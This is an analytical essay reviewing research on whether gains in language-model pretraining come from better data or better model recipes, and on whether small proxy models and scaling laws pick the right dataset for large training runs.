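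It is harder to tell which way the study's other limits skew the results. All the models used the same tokenizer, so the study leaves out any gains from better ones. Patel and Han did little tuning, which could hurt recipes that are sensitive to their settings. They included no synthetic data, although they say that the labs obviously use it widely. They repeated some experiments with different random seeds, but ran each combination in their grid only once.

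Their main warning is that compute efficiency doesn't capture everything that work on models achieves. Much of that work has made larger training runs possible by keeping training stable and networks within memory limits. Other work saves time without saving operations. FlashAttention, for example, calculates attention faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so its multiplier would be 1 in any study that counts operations, however much time and money it saves. Years of such work could barely change the 3.7 figure.

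### Why an 88 percent fit leaves room for an interaction

To check whether the gains were independent, Patel and Han fitted a formula to the scores in their grid, taken at a budget of about 3 × 10^18 operations. It gives each corpus and each model recipe a fixed number of points:

score = baseline + corpus effect + model effect

This formula explains 88% of the variance in the scores, and Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. That seems a fair description of the broad trend, because the formula would have fitted much worse if the benefit of newer corpora had depended mainly on using a particular model recipe.

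The formula leaves only 12% of the variance unexplained, but because variance is squared, its typical error is √0.12, or about 35%, of the typical spread in the scores. If scores typically lie 5 points from their average, the formula typically misses by about 1.7 points, which may be more than the difference between two good modern corpora. One run per cell is not enough to tell how much of the error is random noise and how much is interaction.

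An additive formula can easily fit well even when the interaction is large. In the invented table of old and new recipes, three scores are 40, 46 and 43, and the fourth is blank. If the two changes together scored 52, the interaction would be 3 points, as much as the new model gains on its own, but an additive formula would still explain 97% of the variance in the four scores.

If the two together scored only 41, so that the better dataset depended on the model, the additive formula would explain 24%. A reversal that large would be obvious in a table of four cells, but in a grid covering seven years, the much larger differences between the oldest and newest corpora could hide one reversed pair. Labs usually need to choose among several recent corpora, not between one from 2019 and one from 2025, and the overall fit gives little information about that choice.

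Interactions can also appear where none exist. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a test of whether removing part of a network changed the benefit of a data treatment. The estimated interaction was −0.69. Both networks had used the same random seed, but the software had drawn its random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 parameter blocks they shared had started with different values. Once the researchers copied the starting values across, the estimate became +0.07, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The smaller network still performed worse overall, but the apparent difference in its response to the data had come from the mismatched starting values.

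### Five training settings and two other architectures

Li and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether the choice of dataset depends on training settings. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on three datasets, using five combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a setting that pulls parameters towards zero). The table gives the models' CORE scores.

| Training settings | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM-Baseline |
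|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 |
| One-tenth of the learning rate | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| Ten times the learning rate | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 |
| One-tenth of the weight decay | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 |
| Ten times the weight decay | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 |

(When they changed the learning rate, they adjusted the weight decay in the opposite direction to keep the product of the two constant.)

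The datasets rank in the same order in every row. DCLM-Baseline with its worst settings beats both of the other datasets with their best, so mistuning within this range would not have hidden its advantage. When datasets differ this much in performance, a data team can work without knowing exactly how the training team will set the learning rate.

The size of the advantage is less stable. RedPajama leads C4 by 0.7 points in one row and by 3.3 in another. Li and colleagues observe that the gaps grow with better settings, but this is only roughly true, since DCLM-Baseline's biggest lead over RedPajama (5.3 points) comes with reduced weight decay rather than the default. An additive formula fitted to these 15 scores explains 96% of the variance, an even better fit than Patel and Han's, although RedPajama's lead over C4 varies almost fivefold.

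Li and colleagues also repeated some of their comparisons with Mamba, a state-space model, and with a transformer that used a few components from Google's Gemma models. Datasets that did well with the original transformer also tended to do well with both alternatives. The Mamba result is more informative because Mamba works so differently from a transformer.

The evidence is a high correlation, though, which doesn't show whether the gaps between datasets stay the same size. The correlation would be perfect even if Mamba gained exactly half as many points as the transformer from every improvement in the data. The check therefore supports stable rankings much more strongly than it supports additivity. It also doesn't show whether nearly equal datasets would keep the same order.

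### When filtering and the learning rate are changed together

Li and colleagues also trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, to see how their fastText quality filter combined with a better learning rate, which was higher and came with lower weight decay.

| | MMLU, unfiltered | MMLU, filtered | CORE, unfiltered | CORE, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
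| Learning rate 0.001 | 25.5 | 38.3 | 39.7 | 44.1 |

At the low learning rate, filtering adds 3.8 points on MMLU. At the higher one it adds 12.8. The interaction is therefore

38.3 − 25.5 − 29.2 + 25.4 = 9.0

Li and colleagues nevertheless say the two improvements seem "to be orthogonal and stack on top of each other". They are right that a lab should adopt both, since the model with both does best. But if "orthogonal" means that each gain is the same with or without the other, the improvements are not orthogonal on MMLU, where more than two-thirds of the 12.8-point gain appears only when both changes are present.

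Separate training and data teams could have misjudged these changes. A training team that used unfiltered data would have found that the higher learning rate adds only 0.1 points on MMLU, whereas it adds 9.1 on filtered data. A data team that tested only at the low learning rate would have recommended the right dataset but underestimated its value by a factor of more than three.

Part of the 9.0 interaction may come from the test rather than from how filtering and the learning rate work together. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so random guessing scores 25%, and both models trained on unfiltered text scored at chance. The higher learning rate may have improved the unfiltered model without raising its score, since a model has to know some answers and also handle the multiple-choice format to score above chance.

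CORE doesn't have this problem, because all four models score far above chance. On CORE, filtering adds 2.7 points at the low learning rate and 4.4 at the higher one, an interaction of 1.7. This is much smaller than 9.0, but the gain from filtering is still about 60% larger with better settings. The exact figure is uncertain because each model was trained only once.

An additive formula can explain most of the variance in scores even when the gains do not simply add up. In the same table, it explains 96% of the variance in the four CORE scores and 82% in the four MMLU scores, although filtering raises MMLU by more than three times as much in one row as in the other.

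### Architectures whose advantage grows with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict Patel and Han. It attributes most of the efficiency gained between 2012 and 2023 to two changes in how developers design and scale models, and hardly any to data.

In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of historical language models and estimated that training had become 22,000 times as efficient over those years. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements responsible. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

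| Change to the model recipe | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's internal values before each attention step, not after | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer in place of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer method of encoding the positions of tokens | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

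None of these comes anywhere near 22,000, and together they gave less than multiplication would predict. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four of the components in older forms. Multiplying the separate gains suggested that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. When they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the older recurrent design, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. (Reading the gains off individual training runs, not off fitted curves, gives 2.7 and 5.9. Both are still well below the products.)

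Their explanation is that the parts of a modern recipe suit one another. Similarly, a modern car with a Model T engine might perform worse than a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines contributed to progress in cars. These interactions are all within the model recipe, so they aren't direct evidence about data, but they show that assuming separate gains multiply is risky.

The missing efficiency seems to come from improvements that become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes on C4 and fitted a curve to each family. With an unavoidable loss of 1.9, the results were

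transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The transformer's exponent is larger in size, so its loss falls faster as compute increases. If we find the compute at which each curve reaches the same loss, and divide the LSTM's by the transformer's, the multiplier turns out to be proportional to the LSTM's compute raised to the power

1 − 0.067/0.093 ≈ 0.28

Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The advantage was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to an advantage of about 77 for the training budgets of 2017. The modern and retro transformers had nearly the same exponent, which suggests that the later changes to the transformer give about the same multiplier at every scale.

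The other change whose benefit grows with scale is the switch from Kaplan's advice on how to spend compute to Hoffmann's. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger network. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of training tokens should grow about as fast as the number of parameters. The switch doesn't fit neatly under either data or model design, since it changes both how much text the lab needs and how big the network is.

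For the training budgets of 2023, the extrapolated gains are 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 for the new balance between parameters and tokens, and 2.6 for everything else they included. The product is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that grow with scale account for 88% of it. (This has nothing to do with Patel and Han's 88%, which describes how well an additive formula fits a grid of scores.)

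The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, about five orders of magnitude short of modern training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also caution that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and comparatively little time on LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The claim that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than any particular figure for 2023.

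### Can both accounts be right?

They mostly answer different questions.

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019–2025 | 2012–2023 |
| What they varied | Model recipes and corpora | Model recipes, and the balance of parameters and tokens |
| How they measured progress | Benchmark scores | Loss on text from C4 |
| Scale | Up to 10^19 operations | Small runs, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 |
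| Main result | 12.0 from data, 3.7 from model recipes | 3,360 in total, mostly from two changes |

The studies' starting dates matter most. Patel and Han begin with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their figure of 3.7 excludes the largest architectural gain that Gundlach and colleagues found. A study beginning in 2012 would have attributed far more to the model. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap, since both find only modest gains at small scale from changes made after the original transformer.

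Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. They trained every model on C4 and measured loss, which would have missed most of the benefit of a corpus that makes a model better at answering questions. Their total is 6.5 times smaller than the factor of 22,000 they set out to explain, and they list data selection as one of several possible reasons. This gap does not show that data contributed at most a factor of 6.5.

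Gundlach and colleagues had assumed, from earlier research, that better datasets were worth a factor of about 3. In a revised version of their paper, they cite Patel and Han's result as a sign that newer datasets such as Ultra-FineWeb could matter more. As they read the DataComp-LM experiments, most older web corpora are within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while Li and colleagues claim a roughly tenfold gain for DCLM-Baseline. The DataComp-LM runs used up to about a thousand times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest, so the tenfold figure is some evidence that large gains from data persist well beyond 10^19 operations.

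*Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports this at a still larger scale. It studies Canon layers, small additions to a network that mix information between neighbouring tokens, and testing them required choosing a training corpus. In Nvidia's runs, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, a high-quality part of the Nemotron-CC corpus gave an average score of 60.1 on ten tasks, against 57.0 for the DataComp-LM corpus and 53.2 for FineWeb-Edu. The spread of about 7 points exceeded the gain from adding Canon layers.

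Each of those runs used nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's largest budget, so the choice among good corpora still matters for models of that size. One possible reason for Nemotron-CC's lead is that it includes text rewritten by a model in varied forms, an improvement Patel and Han left out. But the comparison sets the full range of three corpora against one small change to an architecture, so it can't show that data matters more than architecture in general. As in Lewontin's argument about heredity, the result depends on the sample, which here means the corpora and architectures being compared.

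### What released models suggest

Liu and colleagues instead looked for patterns among 92 transformers that other people had already trained. The models dated from 2019 to 2024 and had between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. They trained a program made of many decision trees to predict each model's benchmark scores, at first using only the number of parameters and training tokens. They then added other features of the data and architecture one at a time for as long as the predictions improved.

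Because many developers don't publish the contents of their corpora, Liu and colleagues also had the models generate thousands of texts without a prompt and sorted them into categories such as web text and code. For models with documented corpora, the share of web-like text a model generated corresponded closely to the share of web text in its training data.

The extra features helped most on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 percentage points. On HumanEval, a programming test, it fell from 8.1 to 6.9. On a set of mathematics questions, the relative improvement was only about 3%.

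The share of code in the corpus was one of the most informative features. Models trained on more code did better at programming and worse at several language tests, and a share of 15 to 25% seemed to balance the two. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained their own 460-million-parameter models on different mixes. About 8% code was best for language tasks alone, and 15 to 25% again looked reasonable for language and programming together. These runs stopped after 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the planned training, so they are only a preliminary check. Code makes up about 7% of Olmo 3's main training mix and roughly a fifth of its midtraining data.

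Architectural choices that didn't affect a model's size had small effects. After a correction for the tendency of noisy results to look large, the newer way of encoding positions was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 0.015. A memory-saving form of attention was associated with an increase of about 0.034, though this estimate was less certain.

This fits Patel and Han's account but is weaker evidence than an experiment. Developers who adopt a newer component may also have better data, more money or more experience, and the analysis can't fully separate these factors. A sample of 92 similar transformers also provides little evidence about larger changes in architecture.

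Beren Millidge had made a similar case with a single comparison in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2, but performs far better. Millidge attributes the improvement almost entirely to more data, and to data closer to the abilities that benchmarks measure. The comparison is persuasive evidence that the basic architecture had changed little, but it is less useful for estimating a compute multiplier, because training on more data also takes more compute and some of the improvement may reflect better preparation for the tests.

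Epoch AI finds both Millidge's case and the idea that some algorithms improve with scale plausible, but isn't sure that either explains the speed of recent progress. Its best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with a plausible range of 2 to 50. Patel and Han's combined 44-fold gain over six years is only about 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's figure includes post-training, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that small experiments with public corpora and recipes miss much of what commercial labs have gained.

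Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, may be part of what is missing. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of BERT, an early language model, with 3% of the training compute. That looks like an enormous gain from better training material only if the compute used to train BERT is ignored.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides benchmark gains into the effects of scale, improvements shared across the industry, advantages specific to one company, and peculiarities of individual models. In one comparison, where much smaller models reached nearly the same performance, shared improvements and company-specific advantages contributed about equally. But a company's advantage could come from a private corpus or a private architecture, and this breakdown doesn't distinguish the two.

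Progress since 2025 may also have a different mix of causes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models on the same private code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models changed in data, architecture and compute over that time, so we can't tell from the losses alone which was responsible. Because the test consists of code, a larger share of code in the training data could account for some of the fall.

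## Does the best dataset depend on the model it is meant for?

Training a full-size model on each of 25 candidate datasets would take too much compute, so a lab trains a small proxy model on each one instead and uses the proxies' scores to predict which dataset will be best for the large model. In DataComp-LM, the smallest test takes less than a hundredth of the GPU time needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens.

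Using a small model to choose a dataset for a large one works only if the datasets rank in the same order for both, even after the training team has tuned the large model to suit its data. The small model's scores don't have to predict the large model's scores. If the lab can test a few finalists at full size, the best dataset only has to rank near the top on the small model.

### How often small models pick the right dataset

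Li and colleagues applied ten curation methods at several sizes and compared the scores of the small models with those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

| Proxy model | Compute, relative to the large model | Correlation with the large model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million parameters | 1/285 | 0.838 |
| 1.4 billion | 1/24 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 1/6 | 0.982 |

These correlations are high, but they are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely the points follow a straight line, not how well the rankings agree. A few very good or very bad methods can raise the correlation even if the middle ones change rank.

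Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, counted how often experiments with small models favor the wrong corpus for a larger one. They trained models on 25 corpora, including C4, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and variants such as Dolma without its code. The models came in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter with three random seeds. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which corpus would give the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at 1 billion parameters.

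Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of these choices right, using roughly 2% of the compute. Random guessing would get 50% right. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so the small models still got about 60 wrong.

Some of these errors are unavoidable because two runs on the same corpus with different seeds give different scores. For some corpora, the standard deviation at 1 billion parameters was as high as 2 points on most tasks. If both corpora in a pair are that noisy, the difference between their three-run averages has a standard error of 2 × √(2/3), or about 1.6 points. A one-point gap on a single task is then weak evidence of which corpus is better, and no proxy could predict it reliably.

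How well small models predict the ranking of corpora for a larger model depends heavily on the benchmark. They could predict the order on ARC-Easy with 100,000 times less compute than the target run, while HellaSwag needed far more, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was close to unpredictable. Magnusson and colleagues found that it often helps to record the probability a small model gives to the correct answer, not just whether it answers correctly. A tiny model's accuracy on programming problems is near zero whatever it trained on, but the probabilities still differ between corpora. Using them raised the share of correct choices between corpora from about chance to 80% on two programming tests, but did not help with mathematics.

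Ranking datasets using small models of one size will fail if one dataset is better for small models and another for large ones. A lab could try to anticipate this by training small models of several sizes on each dataset, fitting a scaling law to each dataset's results, and comparing the extrapolated curves. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking at one size. They take this as a sign that few datasets really change rank between the small models and the large one. The curves they observed crossed often, but noise makes it hard to tell which crossings are real.

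### A small change in learning rate can reverse the order

DataDecide used the same training settings for every corpus at each model size. Wang and colleagues object that this common practice, meant to make comparisons fair, can favour whichever dataset happens to suit those settings.

Their clearest example compares DCLM-Baseline with a more strictly deduplicated version. They trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on each, at two similar learning rates, both close to the best for a model of that size. The original dataset gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better on both at the slightly higher rate. Each result is an average over three seeds. A data team's choice between these two rates would have changed which dataset it recommended.

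To explain how this can happen, Wang and colleagues consider a single training step. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the training text, which is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest. Let v be the same for the validation text, on which the lab measures the model. The optimizer moves the parameters against g by a distance that depends on the learning rate η, and the validation loss then changes by approximately

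−η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

The first term measures alignment. If a step that improves predictions on the training text also improves them on the validation text, v · g is large and the loss falls. The second term measures curvature through H, which describes how quickly the slope of the validation loss changes as the parameters move. If the slope changes quickly, a long step can overshoot.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the change in loss at learning rate η is −1.0η + 4η² for dataset A and −0.9η + 2η² for dataset B. A has better alignment (the η term) but worse curvature (the η² term). At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss falls by 0.0096 with A and 0.0088 with B, so A looks better. At 0.1, it falls by 0.06 with A and 0.07 with B. The order flips at 0.05, where A's better alignment exactly offsets its worse curvature.

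A real training run has many thousands of steps, so this is only an intuition, but it fits the example well. Wang and colleagues think DCLM-Baseline does better with smaller learning rates because its deduplication is looser. They also varied batch size, weight decay and tokens per parameter, and found that the rankings were most sensitive to the learning rate.

### Training the proxy very slowly

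Tuning the proxy separately for every dataset would multiply the number of runs, so Wang and colleagues propose training each proxy at a tiny learning rate η instead, about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, compared with a typical 3 × 10⁻⁴ for such models. The curvature term contains η² and the alignment term only η, so reducing η makes curvature matter less. The resulting proxies are poor language models, but they better predict which datasets will work best for the full-size model.

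To test this, Wang and colleagues built 23 data recipes. Ten were different mixtures of the Pile's sources, three were well-known web corpora, six mixed better and worse web pages in different proportions, and four were versions of DCLM-Baseline with different rules about repetition. They tuned the larger models separately for each recipe, which is largely why the project took more than 20,000 training runs.

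With standard learning rates, the ranking of data recipes in three kinds of small proxy model (70 to 125 million parameters) had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the ranking in the target model, a tuned GPT-2 Large (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). With tiny learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxies. It was above 0.95 when the target was a different kind of transformer with 1 billion parameters.

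They also prove that this should work for random-feature models, a simplified kind of network. If the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two datasets will very probably rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide network. Transformers are much more complicated, so the experiments are the better reason to trust the method.

Wang and colleagues explain that alignment measures how similar the training text is to the validation text "from the neural network's perspective", so a proxy trained this way will tend to favour whichever dataset most resembles the text a lab tests it on. Their main validation text was the Pile, and ten of the 23 recipes came from the Pile. The method also improved predictions on benchmarks, which is reassuring, but a lab that chose unrepresentative validation text could get a very consistent ranking of datasets by the wrong criterion.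 The experiments also used models with at most 1 billion parameters and never repeated training text.

### Are close datasets the problem?

Li and colleagues found that results on small models predict results on large ones well, but Wang and colleagues found that a slight change in learning rate can reverse which dataset looks better. Both could be right if small models reliably rank datasets that differ a lot but not those that are nearly the same.

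Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The reversal involved two versions of one dataset, whereas DCLM-Baseline kept its large lead over C4 and RedPajama under all the training settings that Li and colleagues tried. Magnusson and colleagues found that the tasks where small-model results are most reliable for choosing a corpus tend to have wide gaps between corpora, little noise between runs, or both. The one-step formula also helps explain the pattern, because curvature can cancel a large advantage in alignment only when the learning rate is high, unless the datasets also differ greatly in curvature.

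Proxies can misrank recipes whose results differ substantially. Wang and colleagues report that a lab that used standard proxies to choose among recipes, and trained only the top few at full size, could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available. Under the standard scaling law, the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by only about 0.05. The two figures come from different models and test texts, but a gap of 0.25 is clearly more than a near-tie. In many of the Pile's subject areas, the standard proxies' rankings also had a near-zero or negative correlation with the large model's.

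So closeness can't explain everything. Model size may explain part of the rest, since the proxies had at most 125 million parameters, and even the 412-million-parameter models in DataComp-LM were noticeably less reliable than the larger ones. The metric may matter too, because Li and colleagues compared benchmark scores while Wang and colleagues mostly compared loss on a varied collection of texts. A direct test would sort the 253 pairs among the 23 recipes by how far apart their results are at full size, and check which pairs produce the errors.

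This supports using small proxy models to discard clearly bad datasets, then testing the close contenders on models closer to the final one. It gives less support for using a small proxy to choose between two versions of a modern corpus, which is probably the choice data teams face most often.

### Does the data change the scaling law itself?

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, make the stronger claim that the best dataset and the best scale depend on each other. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl, 14 with filters and 9 with text rewritten by a language model. They trained more than 2,000 transformers with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on these datasets, and fitted the standard scaling law separately for each dataset.

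All five constants changed with the data, including the exponents α and β, which determine how fast the loss falls as the model or the amount of text grows. Gundlach and colleagues found that the exponents also differ between transformers and LSTMs, although earlier studies, according to Ardalani and colleagues, had found that a change of architecture mainly alters the coefficients A and B. If data changes the exponents, it also changes how a lab should divide its compute between parameters and tokens.

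The reason follows from the standard law. With C ≈ 6ND, a larger model leaves fewer tokens for the same compute. The loss is lowest when moving a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

best N ∝ C^a, with a = β/(α + β)

The best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). Ardalani and colleagues report a = 0.477 for a corpus before they removed offensive and inappropriate pages, and a = 0.299 afterwards. Suppose a lab now gets 100 times as much compute:

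| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size grows by | 100^0.477 ≈ 9.0 | 100^0.299 ≈ 4.0 |
| Best number of tokens grows by | 100^0.523 ≈ 11.1 | 100^0.701 ≈ 25.2 |

If these exponents are right, a team that planned its model using the unfiltered text but trained it on the filtered text would make the model too large and use too few tokens.

At the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, the projections are dramatic. The best model size differs between datasets by a factor of up to 14, the best number of tokens by up to 13, and the best number of tokens per parameter by up to 182. (The last figure is no extra surprise. At a fixed budget, a model 14 times smaller trains on about 14 times as many tokens, so the two differences multiply.)

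These projections go far beyond the experiments. The models trained on filtered text had at most about 8 billion parameters and saw at most about 40 billion tokens, so Llama 3.1 used roughly 20,000 times as much compute as the largest run within those limits. Across a gap that large, a small error in an exponent leads to a very large error in the projection. Another table of exponents in the same paper implies a = 0.42 before the filter and 0.31 after it. With those values, a hundredfold increase in compute would make the best model about 7 times as large before the filter and 4 times as large after it, a smaller difference than the earlier figures of 9 and 4.

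The fits also put E, the unavoidable loss, close to zero in 59% of the combinations of training and test text, which is impossible for real text. Ardalani and colleagues developed a more stable method that cut this failure to 3.3%, and the constants still shifted with the data. The shifts are therefore probably real, but the factors of 14 and 182 come from the original, less stable fits.

Some of the fitted constants also give implausible losses within the range of the experiments. The constants for one filtered dataset predict a loss of about 7.7 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, while Hoffmann and colleagues' constants predict about 2.3. A different tokenizer and test text could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

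Wang and colleagues' work raises a further doubt, because all 2,000 models had the same peak learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁴, whatever their size or dataset. If that rate suits some datasets better at one model size than at another, that alone will give their curves different slopes.

Ardalani and colleagues often saw the scaling curves for different datasets cross, so they advise labs to compare datasets by those curves and to test them near the intended scale. Testing near the intended scale is sound advice whether or not the exact exponents hold up. Comparing scaling curves is harder to put into practice, because the eight scaling-law methods in DataDecide did no better than a simple ranking.

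Other researchers describe data quality with laws in which the exponents never move. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, quality affects only the data term. Han, Saria and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Scaling Laws*, add a second effect. They write ρ for the share of useful information that survives some change to the data, and propose

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β ρ^ν) + E + κ(1 − ρ)^μ

where ν, κ and μ are fitted constants. If nothing is lost, ρ is 1 and this becomes the standard law. If information is lost, a model needs more text to reach the same loss, and the last term leaves a permanent gap that no amount of text can close. *Scaling Laws Revisited* has no such gap. In its formula, enough bad text is eventually as good as clean text.

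Neither law's correction for quality includes model size N, so under both laws cleaner text helps models of every size equally. Cleaner text also shrinks the data term, which makes the best model size for a given compute budget larger by the same factor at every budget. In the fits by Ardalani and colleagues, by contrast, removing offensive pages made the best model size grow more slowly with compute.

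The disagreement may come from how each group changed the text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* adds controlled amounts of noise. Han and colleagues re-encode the tokens, either reversibly or by merging distinct ones. Both methods damage a fixed body of text, whereas a web filter changes which pages are in the corpus, and therefore which subjects and styles a model can learn. Laws with fixed exponents may describe the effects of noise well but leave out much of the effect of curation.

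### How repeated text changes the best model size

High-quality text is often too scarce to use each token only once, so labs repeat it. Lovelace and colleagues model the harm this can do with an extra term. Let U be the number of unique tokens and R the number of additional passes through them after the first. Their simplest law is

L = A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + E + P × R × N/U

Repeated tokens still count as training text in the second term, but they also add an overfitting penalty. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. P is a fitted constant.

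Since the penalty contains N, the law might seem to recommend a small model. At a fixed budget it does the opposite. Compute is 6N × U(1 + R), so N × R equals C/(6U) − N, and the penalty becomes

P × (C/(6U) − N)/U

which gets smaller as the model gets larger. A larger model suffers more from each repeat, but it uses up the budget in fewer passes.

Lovelace and colleagues tested a more exact version of the law, with four fitted constants in the penalty, by training the models that different laws recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the results were as follows. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

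| Law used to plan the run | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard law, which treats repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| An earlier law in which repeats lose value but do no direct harm | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues' law | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Their plan was also the best in the other two cases they tried, both with smaller budgets.

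Training settings also affect which dataset is best. Weight decay discourages a model from fitting particular passages too closely. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, the fitted penalty P fell by about 70%. Strong weight decay made models slightly worse when they saw each token only once, so it helps only when text is scarce relative to compute.

In one test with 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the best plan with ordinary weight decay was to train a 3-billion-parameter model for two passes over the data. This gave a perplexity of 23.13. With strong weight decay, the best plan was a 1-billion-parameter model and six passes, which gave a better perplexity of 20.34. A data team that wants to limit how often a page appears therefore needs to know the weight decay, which the training team normally chooses.

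Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, instead estimate how much a repeated token is worth compared with a new one. In their law, repeats never do harm, but their total value approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling is 2, even endless repetition is worth only as much as adding twice the original amount of new text. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on text from Dolma 3 and found

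ceiling = K × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

where D is now the number of unique tokens and K is a fitted constant. Qin and colleagues conclude that repetition becomes less valuable both as models grow and as the number of tokens per parameter rises. They recommend the common practice of four passes only for models of around 3 billion parameters with about 20 unique tokens per parameter, and fewer passes at larger scales.

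This conclusion compares models whose corpora grow along with them. A data team usually has one corpus and wants to know whether a larger model should see it less often. For that purpose, we can collect the powers of N:

ceiling = K × D^−0.42 × N^0.01

According to this fit, the value of repeating a given corpus depends on the size of the corpus and hardly at all on the size of the model. That conflicts with Lovelace and colleagues, who found that larger models overfit faster on the same text.

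Weight decay may explain part of the conflict. Qin and colleagues searched for good values, from 0.1 to 1.6, while Lovelace and colleagues held it fixed within each set of runs. If strong weight decay removes most of the harm from repetition, it could also remove much of the difference between large and small models. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the first exponent runs from −0.71 to −0.15, so model size could have a real effect in either direction.

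Qin and colleagues also compared repetition with paraphrasing, in which another language model rewrites each document in up to 16 ways. They found that paraphrasing suits small models and small amounts of data, and they expect it to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more, or with large amounts of data. But here too the better choice depends mostly on the size of the corpus. Their constants imply that paraphrasing beats repetition when a corpus has fewer than roughly 2 to 4 billion tokens, across models from 90 million to 7 billion parameters.

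The paraphrasing model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so a stronger one might be useful for longer. Nemotron-CC, which includes rewritten text, worked well even for training 8-billion-parameter models.

### How strict should the filter be?

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat more of it. The value of filtering therefore depends on the compute budget, an argument that *Scaling Laws Revisited* credits to Goyal and colleagues (2024). Researchers can use the 2026 laws to estimate how quickly that value changes with the budget.

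Suppose a lab is training a 3-billion-parameter model on 240 billion tokens, and can use either a strict filter that leaves 60 billion tokens or a loose one that leaves 240 billion. The strictly filtered text would need four passes instead of one. With Qin and colleagues' constants, four passes through 60 billion tokens are worth about 155 billion new ones. The strict filter is therefore the better choice only if each token it keeps is worth at least about 1.5 times (240/155) as much as a token from the looser corpus.

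If the run lasts four times as long, the strict corpus needs 16 passes and the loose one needs four. The repeated data is then worth about 184 billion new tokens for the strict corpus and 496 billion for the loose one, so the strict filter has to keep text that is 2.7 times as valuable per token to match the loose one. Lengthening a run could therefore easily change which filter is best.

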